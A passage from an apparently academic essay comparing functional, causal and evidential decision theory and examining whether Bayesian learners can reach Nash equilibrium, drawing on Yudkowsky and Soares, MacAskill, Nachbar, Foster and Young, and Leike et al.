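Skyrms later studied a rule that treats each round of thought as an observation. With the same starting probabilities, this rule also leads to opting out. Harper notes that it can reach the better outcome only if the first player is initially more likely to play left than right, or if the second player is initially more than 60% likely to play left. Anyone who wants to reject the equal starting probabilities as irrational must therefore reason about the game before the deliberation begins. Harper points out that classical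 game theorists arrive at their probabilities in much the same way, instead of taking a starting point as given.

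## Functional decision theory, and whether it is an equilibrium theory

The man in Damascus can't settle on a city because CDT has him hold Death's location fixed while he compares his options. Functional decision theory (FDT) doesn't hold it fixed. Death's book contains an accurate prediction of how the man decides, so a follower of FDT in his place supposes that if she decided differently, the book would list a different city.

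*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) treats a decision as the output of a mathematical function whose inputs are an agent's beliefs, goals and observations. Under the theory, the agent should choose the output that is best when every system computing this function produces it, whether that system is her own body, an exact copy of her or a predictor's model of her.

### Subjunctive dependence

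Suppose a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both add 6288 and 1048. If one displays 7336, you can be fairly sure that the other does too, although neither affects the other. When two systems compute the same function, Yudkowsky and Soares say that their behaviour *subjunctively depends* on that function. Causal dependence is a special case. If a scribe writes down whatever the Paris calculator displays, her writing also depends on the calculation. Coincidences don't count as subjunctive dependence. If both calculators happen to be pink, the Tokyo one would still be pink had the Paris one been green.

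A follower of CDT imagines changing her act and everything it causes. A follower of FDT imagines changing her function's output and everything that subjunctively depends on it. The formula is

FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = argmax over *a* in *A* of E(*V* | do(FDT(*P̲*, *G̲*, *x̲*) = *a*)).

- *P* is the agent's probability distribution over the variables in her model of the world.
- *G* is a graph whose arrows show which variables would change if others did. It includes logical and mathematical dependence as well as causation.
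- *x* is what she has observed.
- *A* is the set of available actions, and *a* is one of them.
- *V* is the utility of the outcome, and E is the expected value under *P*.
- FDT(*P̲*, *G̲*, *x̲*), with the underlining, is a variable inside her model that stands for the output of her own decision procedure on these inputs. She can have a name for this output without knowing what it is.
- "do" is an operator from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It sets a variable to a value, recalculates everything downstream of it in *G*, and leaves the rest alone.
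- "argmax" picks the action with the highest resulting value.

In the same notation, CDT maximises E(*V* | do(ACT = *a*), OBS = *x*), where ACT is the agent's physical act and OBS is her observation. So the two theories intervene on different variables. CDT also has her update her probabilities on *x*, while in FDT *x* only identifies which output she is choosing.

### The copy dilemma, Newcomb's problem and the hitchhiker

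When an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, her graph has arrows from the function's output to her own act and to the copy's. If the function outputs "cooperate", both cooperate and she gets 3. If it outputs "defect", both defect and she gets 1. FDT therefore recommends cooperation. The payoffs of 5 and 0 are irrelevant because no output of the function leads to them.

In Newcomb's problem, the arrows run from the function's output to her act and to the prediction. The two outputs therefore have the same values as the two acts do under EDT, $900,000 for one box and $101,000 for both, and FDT recommends taking one box. Yudkowsky and Soares consider the objection that once she has finished this reasoning, she is nearly certain to take one box and therefore confident that the million is there, so she might as well take both. They answer that to imagine taking both, she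 has to imagine the function giving a different output, which changes the prediction too. Her comparison doesn't depend on how likely she thinks she is to take one box, so learning what she will do gives her no reason to reconsider.

*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020) uses a case of blackmail to separate FDT from EDT. A homeowner hears a rumour of termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor who knows the truth writes to her that he sent the letter only because exactly one of two things is true: there are no termites and she will pay him $1,000 on receiving it, or there are termites and she will not pay. Once she has the letter, paying would prove that she has no termites, so EDT recommends paying. But her decision affects only when she gets such letters, not whether she has termites. Suppose the probability of termites is 10%. If she would refuse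 to pay, her average loss is $100,000. If she would pay, the letter comes whenever there are no termites, and her average loss is $100,900. FDT and CDT both recommend refusing.

FDT differs from both CDT and EDT in the problem known as Parfit's hitchhiker. A driver finds a man dying in the desert and will take him to the city only if she believes he will pay her $1,000 when they arrive. She can detect a lie 99% of the time, and being left behind would cost him the equivalent of $1,000,000. Once he is in the city, paying gains him nothing. CDT and EDT both recommend keeping the money, so the driver will probably detect that he wouldn't pay and leave him in the desert.

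A follower of FDT asks what output his function should give for someone who has reached the city. His expected loss is 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000, or $10,990, if the output is "pay", and 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000, if it is "refuse". So he pays, even though he is already safe.

To reach this verdict, he must evaluate the output as if he did not yet know he had been rescued. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, call this feature "updatelessness" and show that EDT and CDT can have it too. An updateless agent chooses a whole policy without taking her current observation into account. They test for this with a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent, and the predictor supplies the million only if he expects the chooser to leave the $1,000 behind when she sees it. Yudkowsky and Soares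 regard this problem as equivalent to the hitchhiker's.

| | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Prisoner's dilemma with a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **EDT** | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| **CDT** | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| **Updateless EDT** | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| **Updateless CDT** | One box | One box | Defect |
| **FDT** | One box | One box | Cooperate |

Updateless CDT takes one box because the chooser's policy causes the prediction. It still defects against a copy, because physically changing one player's policy does not change the copy's. So among these problems, only the copy dilemma separates FDT from a version of CDT that chooses policies.

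### Certain death, and a coin worth buying

In Yudkowsky and Soares's version of Death in Damascus, survival is worth $1,000,000, fleeing to Aleppo costs $1,000, and Death always predicts correctly which city the agent will be in. A follower of FDT expects to die in either city, so she stays in Damascus and saves the $1,000. A follower of CDT has the same trouble settling on a city as before. If he deliberates as Joyce proposes, he stops at a 50.05% probability of staying, and he may then spend $1,000 on fleeing to Aleppo and die there.

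Levinstein and Soares discuss a harder case for CDT, from the philosopher Arif Ahmed. Travel is now free and survival is worth $1,000. For $1, the man can buy a coin whose fall Death cannot predict, and use it to choose the city. The coin would save him half the time, so under FDT it is worth $499 and choosing either city directly is worth nothing. The coin is also worth $499 under CDT, but a follower of CDT treats Death's location as independent of his own choice, so at least one city always looks worth $500 or more to him. He therefore turns down the coin and dies. This is strong evidence against the versions of CDT that Joyce and Arntzenius defend, though Levinstein and Soares allow that some other version might recommend the coin. It is weaker evidence for FDT, because a follower of EDT would also buy the coin.

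### Optimisation without mutual best response

Mutual cooperation is not a Nash equilibrium even when the players are copies, because the Nash condition requires that neither player could gain by changing strategy while the other's stays fixed. An FDT agent treats its choice as the choice of every system that computes the same function, so it never compares mutual cooperation with defecting while the other player cooperates.

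The same difference appears in Hawk-Dove. Suppose two copies each play Hawk with probability *q*, using separate sources of chance. With the payoffs given earlier, each can expect

−*q*² + 2*q*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *q*)² = 1 − 2*q*².

This is highest at *q* = 0, so FDT recommends that both play Dove, and each gets 1. In the symmetric Nash equilibrium, *q* = 1/2 and each gets 1/2. Both playing Dove is not a Nash equilibrium, because either player could get 2 by switching alone to Hawk.

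A defender of equilibrium could redescribe the problem so that the function is the only player and the copies carry out its choice. Cooperation is then an equilibrium, but only because a lone player's best response is its best option. This redescription removes the mutual fit between separate players' choices and beliefs that made equilibrium an interesting condition.

FDT still recommends best response in some cases. A driver among strangers whose choices don't depend on her decision function should keep to whichever side she expects them to use, as CDT also recommends. If every driver reasons this way and their expectations are correct, they are at a Nash equilibrium. FDT doesn't determine which equilibrium that is or explain how their expectations came to match.

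Functional decision theory is also as static as Nash equilibrium. Its formula takes *P* and *G* as given and compares the outputs once to find the best. Yudkowsky and Soares describe this as a step-by-step procedure, but the steps are a calculation that neither changes the agent's function nor specifies how she should learn. They count it as an advantage that she needs no process like Joyce's for revising the probabilities of her own acts. Comparing finitely many outputs always yields at least one best output, whereas Skyrms's deliberator might never settle. But the formula doesn't explain how an agent came to compute this function, or why anyone else computes it too.

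### Superrationality and dependency equilibria

Two older static ideas also permit cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter proposed superrationality in his *Scientific American* column in 1983. He argued that a symmetric game has one correct answer, which all rational players will find, so they can ignore any outcome in which their choices differ. In the prisoner's dilemma, that leaves mutual cooperation, which gives each player 3, and mutual defection, which gives each player 1.

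Hofstadter derives the players' agreement from their rationality, whereas FDT requires their choices to depend on a shared function. He had twenty acquaintances play the game for the payoffs used here, in dollars, with each making a single choice that applied against all the others. Fourteen defected and earned $43 each, while the six who cooperated earned $15 each, so his premise was false of this group. A follower of FDT among them would have had to judge how many of the others reasoned as she did.

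The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn introduced dependency equilibria in 2003. Like a correlated equilibrium, a dependency equilibrium is a joint distribution over the players' actions. Write *p*(*b* | *a*) for the probability that the other player does *b* given that this player does *a*, and *u*(*a*, *b*) for her payoff. The distribution is a dependency equilibrium if every action *a* that she might take maximises

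∑ *p*(*b* | *a*) *u*(*a*, *b*), summed over *b*,

and the same is true of the other player. In a correlated equilibrium, a player who considers disobeying the mediator keeps the probabilities that her recommendation gave her. Spohn has her use the probabilities that go with the act she is considering, as EDT does.

If two players nearly always both cooperate and otherwise both defect, each expects 3 given that she cooperates and 1 given that she defects. Certain mutual cooperation is the limit of such distributions as defection becomes rarer, and Spohn's full definition uses such limits to evaluate acts of probability zero. Mutual cooperation is therefore a dependency equilibrium. Mutual defection is one too, because every Nash equilibrium satisfies the definition if the players' acts are independent.

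| | What a player holds fixed when comparing her acts | Permitted in the prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| **Nash equilibrium** | The others' strategies | Defection |
| **Correlated equilibrium** | The others' probabilities, given her recommendation | Defection |
| **Dependency equilibrium** | The others' probabilities, given each of her acts | Cooperation or defection |
| **Superrationality** | The premise that everyone chooses alike | Cooperation |
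| **FDT** | What depends on her function | Cooperation with a copy |

Spohn's condition shows that cooperation is consistent with a certain pattern of correlation, whatever the source of that pattern. FDT is more demanding because it requires the agent to know which correlations come from her function and to ignore the rest.

### What would follow from a different output

If a function outputs "cooperate" on some input, it does so necessarily, just as 6288 + 1048 is necessarily 7336. So to evaluate defection, an agent whose function outputs "cooperate" must work out what would follow from something impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares say FDT's main drawback relative to CDT is that there is no satisfactory account of such reasoning. They would like an operator that makes a logical statement true and updates everything else to match, but it's not clear how to define one. Instead they assume that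 the agent already has the graph *G*, whose arrows record what would change.

Levinstein and Soares show how much the graph matters with a variant of Joyce's shooting problem. A hit is worth 10, a miss −30 and not shooting 0. One person in five has a lesion that makes them more likely to shoot and certain to miss if they do. This description is enough for CDT, but FDT also needs to be told how the lesion bypasses the decision function, because no lesion can alter the output of a fixed mathematical function. In the version they work out, the function only sometimes has control. When it does, a shot is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2, so FDT recommends shooting.

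In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, William MacAskill (2019) doubts that the right graph exists. He argues that if one truth of arithmetic were false, the rest of mathematics would be different too, and so would the laws of physics. An agent who imagined a different output would then have to imagine a world without atoms, and this would not help it choose between one box and two.

Yudkowsky and Soares point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though that supposition may well be contradictory. The comparison works best for an agent who hasn't yet worked out her own output, because each output is still possible as far as she knows. It helps less once she can prove what she will do.

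A defender of FDT who had read MacAskill's draft replied in the comments that the problem would be damning if another theory could avoid it, but that none can. EDT has trouble too, since an agent who can prove that she won't perform an act cannot condition on performing it. The defender argued that CDT also has the problem because physics is mathematics, so supposing something about physics is supposing something about mathematics. Another commenter objected that one can define a sudden change in a physical system without changing any mathematics, and the defender withdrew the argument. CDT still seems to have an advantage on this point.

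### When two processes compute the same function

Even with an account of impossible suppositions, an agent would have to know which other systems compute her function. MacAskill argues that there is often no fact about this to know. He imagines a foreign calculator that works like an ordinary one but shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one doesn't. The two calculators compute different functions if the sign means the same thing in both places, but they compute the same function in different notation if its meaning is reversed abroad. MacAskill holds that the physical processes don't settle which description is right. If so, whether a predictor's simulation runs the chooser's function also depends on interpretation, and so does what FDT recommends.

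One commenter replied that the calculators are isomorphic and that this is all FDT requires. Isomorphic here means that a fixed translation turns the outputs of one into those of the other. For example, a simulation that outputs "deux boîtes" matches a chooser who outputs "two boxes". We can tell which translation is relevant from what the predictor then does with the opaque box.

This answers the calculator example, but MacAskill has a broader worry. Most accounts of physical computation allow one process to implement many functions. If part of the American economy happened to match the agent's function under some translation, she would have to imagine the economy changing with her choice. A natural restriction is that one translation must work for every input. The foreign calculator passes because its answers still match when someone enters a new sum, but an accidental match with the economy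 would probably need a new translation each time. The restriction would exclude many false matches, but it does not fully explain when two processes compute the same function. The defender who had read the draft agreed that a successful account must exclude such matches, and called this requirement one of the main obstacles to finding an account.

A predictor can also be accurate without computing anything like the chooser's function. In one of MacAskill's examples, the predictor knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two. Levinstein and Soares accept that FDT recommends taking both boxes in such cases, and give their own example of a predictor who looks only at eye colour. MacAskill thinks this removes much of the motivation for FDT, because the appeal of taking one box never seemed to depend on the predictor's method. Several commenters replied that taking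 both boxes is the right choice here. Leaving the $1,000 behind doesn't change an English chooser's nationality, so she gains nothing by it. Even EDT recommends both boxes if she knows the method, because her choice then gives her no evidence about the box beyond what she already has from her nationality.

MacAskill also describes a series of cases in which a bare physical cause of people's choices gradually becomes a full predictor. At some point a tiny physical change would switch FDT's recommendation from two boxes to one. The defender replied that any theory based on expected value switches abruptly when one option overtakes another. This is a good reply if dependence comes in degrees, so that the values change gradually before they cross. Levinstein and Soares acknowledge that FDT needs a theory of similarity between functions, which would supply such degrees, and that nobody has a full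 one.

### Whether an agent could learn the dependence

An agent might try to avoid the question of sameness by estimating how closely others' choices track her own. Suppose the other player in the prisoner's dilemma makes the same choice as she does with probability *r*, whichever she chooses. Cooperation is then worth 3*r*, and defection is worth *r* + 5(1 − *r*), or 5 − 4*r*. Cooperation is better if *r* is above 5/7, or about 71%. If she has watched 100 pairs of similar players and the choices matched in 80 of them, she might set *r* at 0.8, which makes cooperation worth 2.4 and defection 1.8.

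The record doesn't show why the choices matched. The players may compute similar functions, or a hidden condition, such as a lesion, may push both toward the same choice although their functions have nothing in common. In the second case, under FDT she should ignore the matches and defect, while under EDT she may still have reason to cooperate.

Researchers usually separate causes from correlations by experiment. As MacDermott and colleagues explain, one can find agents in the same situation, assign their acts at random and record the results. But if an experimenter forces one of two exact copies to defect, the other still cooperates. The experiment would find no dependence between the copies, although FDT treats their choices as completely dependent. To detect the dependence, the experimenter would have to change the function in both copies, which requires already knowing which systems compute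 it. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that FDT has an "epistemic problem", since no one can yet say, even in principle, how its followers could learn about such dependencies. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves call this perhaps the largest open problem for the theory.

Some defenders are more hopeful. Levinstein and Soares note that an agent can infer some of the dependencies from her conditional probabilities. The defender who answered MacAskill suggested that a robot playing repeatedly against an exact simulation of itself might more easily infer that it controls the simulation than that the two run on separate computers, but cautioned that ordinary methods of causal inference would reach this result by accident.

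MacDermott and colleagues propose updateless EDT as a probable substitute for FDT. It needs only the observed correlation between policies and outcomes, and it gives the same verdicts as FDT in all three of their test problems. They think the two differ only in cases that philosophers consider questionably defined, such as those where a lesion influences the choice. Updateless EDT may be enough for practical purposes, but an agent who acts on the correlation alone follows a form of EDT, even when she does what FDT recommends.

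She would be following FDT if she had another reason to believe in the dependence, such as having read both players' source code, and used the record only to estimate its strength. Her choice would then depend partly on what she happened to observe. If the choices had matched 65 times in 100 instead of 80, cooperation would be worth 1.95 and defection 2.4, so the same function with the same payoffs would output defection.

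## Whether failures of learning count against equilibrium as a norm

An agent who estimates from past play how closely others' choices track her own can get the estimate wrong. A defender of FDT would attribute the error to a gap in her information and keep FDT as the standard. Equilibrium theorists likewise keep their standard when populations cycle or overshoot. Imitators who never settle are no more a reason to revise the theory of ideal choice than pupils who keep getting a sum wrong are a reason to revise arithmetic.

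Wagner found that imitation can lead to chaos in a game with two strategies, but he drew a conclusion only about equilibrium as an explanation. One of his examples is the biologist Ronald Fisher's account of why many species have about as many males as females. Whenever one sex is scarcer, parents who produce more of it have an advantage, so an even ratio is an equilibrium. That equilibrium explains the observed ratio only if some process brings populations to it.

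Someone who thinks failures of learning bear on equilibrium as a norm needs a further argument. She could show that ideal agents also fail to learn equilibrium, or that a standard loses its authority when no procedure can reach it. She could also argue that when a game has several equilibria, the learning process helps determine what a player ought to do.

### Ideal agents who learn

The best-known result about ideal learners supports equilibrium. In *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, Kalai and Lehrer (1993) considered players who repeat a game forever and know their own payoffs but not necessarily anyone else's. A strategy for the repeated game gives the probability of each action after every possible history, so it includes how a player reacts to what she sees. Each player starts with a prior over the others' strategies, picks a strategy that maximises her expected payoff over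 time, and updates by Bayes's rule.

The theorem assumes absolute continuity, which means that each player gives positive probability to every set of infinite sequences of play that has positive probability under the players' actual strategies. Her probabilities come from her prior combined with her own strategy. It isn't enough for her to regard every finite run of play as possible. Someone who is certain that a coin is fair regards every finite run as possible, but if the coin lands heads 60% of the time, she gives probability zero to the long-run frequency that is sure to occur, and she will keep predicting 50% forever.

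A simpler condition, which is sufficient but not necessary, is that the prior contains a "grain of truth". This means that it has the form

*α* × (the others' true strategies) + (1 − *α*) × (anything else), with *α* > 0.

A small *α* is enough because the player's probability for any history is then at least *α* times its true probability. Each bad forecast tends to lower the ratio of her probability to the true one, and that ratio can't fall below *α*, so the number of bad forecasts she can make is limited. If *α* is 1/1000, a standard inequality from information theory limits the expected number of rounds in which her forecast is off by 0.1 or more to about 345.

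Once all players forecast well and respond optimally to their forecasts, play is close to that of a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. The players may still be wrong about what would happen after moves that nobody makes. With two players, these errors don't affect the result, because one can rewrite the strategies at those unreached points to match the beliefs without changing what the players actually do.

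The repeated prisoner's dilemma illustrates the condition. The payoffs are those used earlier, and a payoff one round later counts for 0.9 as much. Each player expects the other to cooperate until a certain date or until he sees a defection, whichever comes first, and then to defect forever. The date may be "never". Against such an opponent, a player who has defected or seen a defection can do no better than keep defecting, so her own best strategy also has this form. If both players give some probability to every date, including "never", each gives some probability to the strategy that the other actually picks.

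Suppose each player thinks it 1/2 likely that the other will never defect first, 1/4 likely that the other will defect from round one, 1/8 from round two, and so on. Defecting from round one is then worth 13 to each player, and never defecting first is worth about 20.5, more than any other option, so both cooperate. After ten rounds each is 99.9% sure that the other will never defect first. But if each had thought it 95% likely that the other would defect from round one and 5% likely that the other would never defect first, defecting at once would have been worth 10.2 and never defecting first 10.05, so both would have defected forever. Cooperation and defection are both equilibrium behaviour in the repeated game, and which one the players reach depends on their priors.

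The condition fails if each player is certain that the other will start in round 10. The best reply is to start in round 9, so both do, and each sees a move to which she had given probability zero. Bayes's rule doesn't define what she should believe next.

Kalai and Lehrer's condition, absolute continuity, requires much less than Aumann and Brandenburger's assumption that players know each other's conjectures. But it still relates one player's prior to a strategy that the other chooses in light of *his* prior, so the players' beliefs must fit together to some degree before the game begins. Sandroni (2000), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Convergence to Nash Equilibrium*, found a weaker condition that convergence requires. He also showed that absolute continuity doesn't exclude any observable behaviour that approaches Nash equilibrium. The difficulty is therefore explaining why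 rational players would have such priors.

### Prediction against optimisation

Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, explains why a player can't guarantee that she will learn her opponent's strategy by giving some probability to every strategy he might use. For any method of forecasting whether the opponent will go left or right, there is a strategy that goes left for sure whenever the forecast probability of left is at most 1/2, and right for sure otherwise. Against this strategy, the forecast is off by at least 1/2 in every round.

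A player can learn to predict only some of the possible strategies. Nachbar calls the strategies in such a set "conventional" and supposes that players slightly prefer them, as they might prefer simple strategies to complicated ones. For learning to lead to equilibrium in this way, each player must be able to learn to predict any conventional strategy, and some conventional strategy must be a best response to her prior.

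In matching pennies, suppose the conventional strategies are "always heads", "always tails" and "toss a fair coin every round", and each player gives some probability to all three. Each can then learn to predict whichever one the other uses. But a player who can learn that her opponent always shows heads should exploit it, and none of the three strategies responds to what the opponent does, so her best response is outside the set. One optimal plan for the player who wants a match is to show whatever her opponent showed in round one in every later round. If he plans instead to show the opposite of her first choice, both repeat a fixed action from round two onwards, whereas in equilibrium both would mix evenly. Tossing a coin would be optimal for both only if neither gave any probability to the other two strategies, in which case they would have started in equilibrium.

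Adding more strategies to the set doesn't help if the additions are even-handed. Nachbar requires that the set meet several conditions, which he calls neutrality:

- It doesn't depend on the payoffs.
- It treats the two players alike, and renaming the actions makes no difference.
- If it includes a strategy, it also includes trivial variants, such as one that shows tails whenever the original shows heads.
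- Giving a player more actions never removes strategies from the set.
- For every strategy that randomises, it includes some strategy that always picks one of the actions the first might have picked.

He proved that no neutral set allows both players to predict and to optimise within it if neither has a weakly dominant action and both are impatient enough. In matching pennies, rock-paper-scissors and some coordination games, the result holds however patient the players are. The theorem does not cover the prisoner's dilemma, because defection is dominant.

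The proof relies on the fact that, for any non-random strategy in matching pennies, there is an opposing strategy that beats it every round. Neutrality puts that opposing strategy in the set of conventional strategies. If a player could learn to predict it, she would foresee losing every round when she could break even by tossing a coin, so her own strategy would not be optimal. Randomised strategies cannot be optimal either, because every non-random strategy they mix would then be optimal too.

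Nachbar draws a further consequence from a version of the game of Chicken.

| | Other plays X | Other plays Y |
|---|---|---|
| **Play X** | 0, 0 | 10, 9 |
| **Play Y** | 9, 10 | 1, 1 |

Suppose a player uses some non-random strategy and her opponent uses exactly the same one. They choose the same action every round and earn 0 or 1, when the other action would have earned 9 or 10. If she could learn to predict him, she would see this and change. She therefore can't follow a best response and also hold a prior that would let her learn to predict an opponent who reasons just as she does. It sounds like a requirement of rationality that whatever is optimal for me I should think possible for you, but in this game no prior can satisfy a strong version of it. (The argument has her hold the opponent's strategy fixed when she looks for a better reply. A follower of FDT facing an actual copy would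 not.)

Nachbar's theorem shows that caution and optimisation don't guarantee successful learning. He doesn't claim that learning must fail, or even that it probably will. He later generalised the theorem in *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar 2003). Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, replies that convergence requires only that players can learn optimal play, not every conventional strategy. This weaker requirement is consistent in many of the games to which Nachbar's theorem applies, including coordination games. Norman's reply gives the equilibrium theorist much of what she wants in those games, though equilibrium was never hard to reach in coordination games.

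### Perfect rationality as an obstacle

The failure is more definite in games close to matching pennies. Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, replace the dollar at stake with prizes. B buys A an ice cream cone if both players show heads and a milkshake if both show tails. When the coins differ, A buys B a coke or a bag of chips. Neither knows exactly how much the other likes each prize. Formally, each payoff is the usual matching pennies payoff plus a small random amount, drawn once from a continuous range before play begins, and each player sees only their own payoffs.

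Suppose first that the players care only about the current round, and that both predict well. If both were sure to choose a particular side, each would foresee the other's choice, and the loser would switch. So at least one of them must be randomising. But a strictly rational player randomises only if both actions are exactly as good, given her forecast. If B forecasts that A will show heads with probability 0.127, her payoffs must satisfy

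0.127 × *u*(H, H) + 0.873 × *u*(T, H) = 0.127 × *u*(H, T) + 0.873 × *u*(T, T),

where *u* is B's payoff and A's action comes first. Her forecast can depend only on her initial beliefs and on past play, and there are finitely many possible histories up to any given round. Only finitely many such equations could therefore apply in that round, while her payoffs come from a continuous range. The probability that they satisfy one of the equations is zero. In every round, then, at least one player predicts badly.

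The economist James Jordan had used a similar argument for players who ignore the future. Foster and Young proved a version that holds for any level of patience, any priors, and any learning rule. With probability one, some player's forecasts never become accurate, and the players' strategies don't approach a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

This is the best answer to the objection that only limited agents fail, because these players have no limits on memory or reasoning. Their perfect rationality contributes to their failure, and an agent whose choices were a little noisy could do better. In stochastic fictitious play, a player whose advantage from heads is *d* might show heads with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*βd*)), where *β* measures how sharply she responds to payoffs. If *β* is 10 and *d* is 0.01, she shows heads 52.5% of the time, while a strictly rational player shows heads every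 time. Fudenberg and Levine note that in matching pennies, the round-by-round behaviour of such noisy players can converge to a mixed equilibrium, which is close to the original one when *β* is large.

One way an equilibrium theorist can respond is that an outside observer may still find equilibrium in the players' average behavior, as under fictitious play. This defends equilibrium as a description of that behavior, but not as a norm the players were supposed to use in making their choices.

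She can also enlarge the game to include the drawing of payoffs. If the players' forecasts are correct on average across all the opponents they might have, they can be in equilibrium in this larger game even though they fail to predict the particular opponent they have. On this account, the players lack a fact that play will never reveal, and equilibrium has not failed. Fudenberg and Levine find it unsatisfactory to explain convergence in one game by assuming equilibrium in a larger one, where players choose learning rules knowing everyone else's. Using the larger game to justify equilibrium has the same weakness, because the theorist must then explain why rational players would be in equilibrium there.

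### Agents who can predict one another

The theorems of Nachbar and of Foster and Young do not rule out a class of ideal agents who satisfy Kalai and Lehrer's condition. Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein constructed one in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016). They wanted a large set of strategies that contains best responses to priors over the set itself. Ordinary computer programs do not form such a set, because a best response to a broad enough prior over all programs has to predict every program, and no program can do that.

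They therefore gave the programs access to a "reflective oracle", an imaginary device that answers questions of the form "is the probability that this program outputs 1 greater than *p*?", even when the program itself consults the oracle. This seems paradoxical, because a program could ask whether it is more likely than not to output 1, and then do the opposite. The oracle avoids the contradiction by answering at random when the probability is exactly *p*. In this example, if it answers "yes" half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time, so the probability is exactly 1/2 and a random answer is allowed.

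With such an oracle, the set contains every computable strategy along with best responses to a wide family of priors over the set. Two players with priors of this kind give each other's strategies positive probability, and if they know the game, they converge to approximate equilibrium. But an optimal Bayesian who doesn't know the environment may stop experimenting too soon. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein showed that agents still converge in this case if they occasionally draw a hypothesis at random from their current beliefs and act on it for a while.

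These agents, however, are not computable, because no program can do what the oracle does. A program can at most produce a series of guesses that eventually settle on the right answers, without any sign of when they have settled. One can therefore approximate these agents but not run them.

The construction doesn't contradict the negative results. Nachbar's theorem applies to every neutral set, so the set used here must fail one of his conditions. It appears to fail the last one, since it need not contain a strategy that breaks the oracle's random ties in a fixed way. Foster and Young draw payoffs from a continuous range, and a program can compute almost none of those numbers exactly, so their theorem allows players with computable payoffs as exceptions.

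This result supports the equilibrium theorist by showing that agents with very broad priors and unlimited reasoning can learn to play an approximate equilibrium. But the agents all consult the same reflective oracle, and the proof that such an oracle exists relies on a fixed-point argument like the one behind Nash's theorem. Different reflective oracles can give different answers, so the players' beliefs fit together partly because they share an oracle.

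She can also still say that Nash equilibrium is the right standard in Foster and Young's game and that the players fall short of it. But it is hard to fault the players, since each responds optimally to her own beliefs and uses all the evidence she will ever get. A one-off wrong guess about an opponent is not a sign of irrationality, and in this game even unlimited experience doesn't correct such guesses.

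### Standards that nobody can reach

If ideal agents sometimes can't reach equilibrium, and ordinary ones seldom have a feasible way to compute it, perhaps it isn't something they ought to reach. The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon made a distinction in the 1970s that supports this argument. He called behaviour substantively rational if it is the right way to achieve given goals under given conditions, and procedurally rational if it results from appropriate deliberation. In chess, for example, a perfect strategy exists, so a substantive theory can recommend playing it, but no player or computer knows what it is. A procedural theory would recommend ways to search a few promising lines and judge the resulting positions.

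Simon's distinction matters even for an agent with unlimited computing power. Fudenberg and Levine observe that a complicated learning rule can do worse than a simple one because it overfits the available data, so an agent with little experience may be better off with the simple rule.

The standard defence is that an ideal may be unreachable and still be correct. No one can check that all her beliefs are consistent, because there are too many of them and they have too many consequences. An inconsistency is still a fault, and removing one is an improvement. Finding an equilibrium is probably intractable in general, but on this view that only shows how far we fall short of the ideal.

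This defence works well for consistency and for chess, but less well for Nash equilibrium, because a single player who moves towards equilibrium may do worse. In matching pennies, suppose that Row wants a match and knows that Column shows heads 60% of the time. Always showing heads earns her 0.2 a round on average, while mixing evenly, as equilibrium requires, earns her nothing. A theorist can reply that Column is the one who should change, but that doesn't help Row decide how to play.

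Whether players can reach equilibrium also depends on the process they are assumed to follow. In the late 1980s Binmore distinguished two kinds. In "eductive" processes, players reach equilibrium before play by working out how the others reason. In "evolutive" processes, they reach it by trial and error over time. He hoped that models of these processes would show which solution concepts suit which environments.

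Binmore modelled reasoning to equilibrium by giving each player a decision procedure that takes a description of the opponent's procedure and outputs an action. An ideal procedure would respond optimally to every opposing one. Nachbar explains that no procedure can do this in matching pennies, even if the players may randomise. The same is true in some games that have an equilibrium without randomising, because there are too many possible opponents. The economist David Canning showed that players can restrict themselves to a set of procedures within which each responds optimally to the others. In games with several equilibria, however, any such set already includes a rule for choosing among them. So even players who can read each other's procedures have to agree on a rule that reasoning about payoffs doesn't supply.

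Dekel doubts that a theorist should wait for a correct account of these processes. He compares the search for the most elementary assumptions to the search for elementary particles, which physicists pursue without putting everything else aside. He also warns that the evolutive side needs more revision than Binmore gave it, since a process slow enough to shape behaviour may well shape preferences too. A theorist who holds preferences fixed while everything else evolves would then judge the players by goals that the process might have changed.

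A player can meet some procedural standards alone. Fudenberg and Levine describe one called universal consistency, which requires that, whatever the others do, a player's average payoff be at least about as high as the best single action would have earned against the actions they actually took. Stochastic fictitious play meets this standard, but exact fictitious play doesn't. They illustrate the failure with a game in which two players each get 1 if they choose different actions, A or B, and nothing if they choose the same one. If both begin by thinking the other is slightly more likely to play B, both play A, then both play B, and they keep alternating together. Each player's frequencies approach half and half, which is the mixed equilibrium, yet both earn nothing, when either could have averaged 1/2 by never changing action.

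In that game, universal consistency rules out a mistake that doesn't show up in the equilibrium frequencies. A player can also follow it without knowing anything about how her opponents think. A stronger standard requires each player's forecasts to match the observed frequencies on the occasions when she makes them. If all the players meet it, play approaches the set of correlated equilibria. An equilibrium theorist can accept all this and still use Nash equilibrium to evaluate outcomes, by asking whether any player could have done better by changing only her own strategy. But she can no longer claim that a player has done something she shouldn't have just by being out of equilibrium.

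### When the process selects the equilibrium

The players in the repeated prisoner's dilemma all reasoned perfectly, but their priors led one pair to cooperate and the other to defect. The learning rule can also determine which equilibrium players reach, even when the payoffs and starting point are the same. Golman and Page (2009), in *Basins of Attraction and Equilibrium Selection Under Different Learning Rules*, compared two rules in symmetric games: the replicator dynamic and the best response dynamic, in which a small, steady share of people switch to whatever action is currently best. From the same starting point, the two rules always lead to the same equilibrium when there are only two actions, but may almost never do so when there are three.

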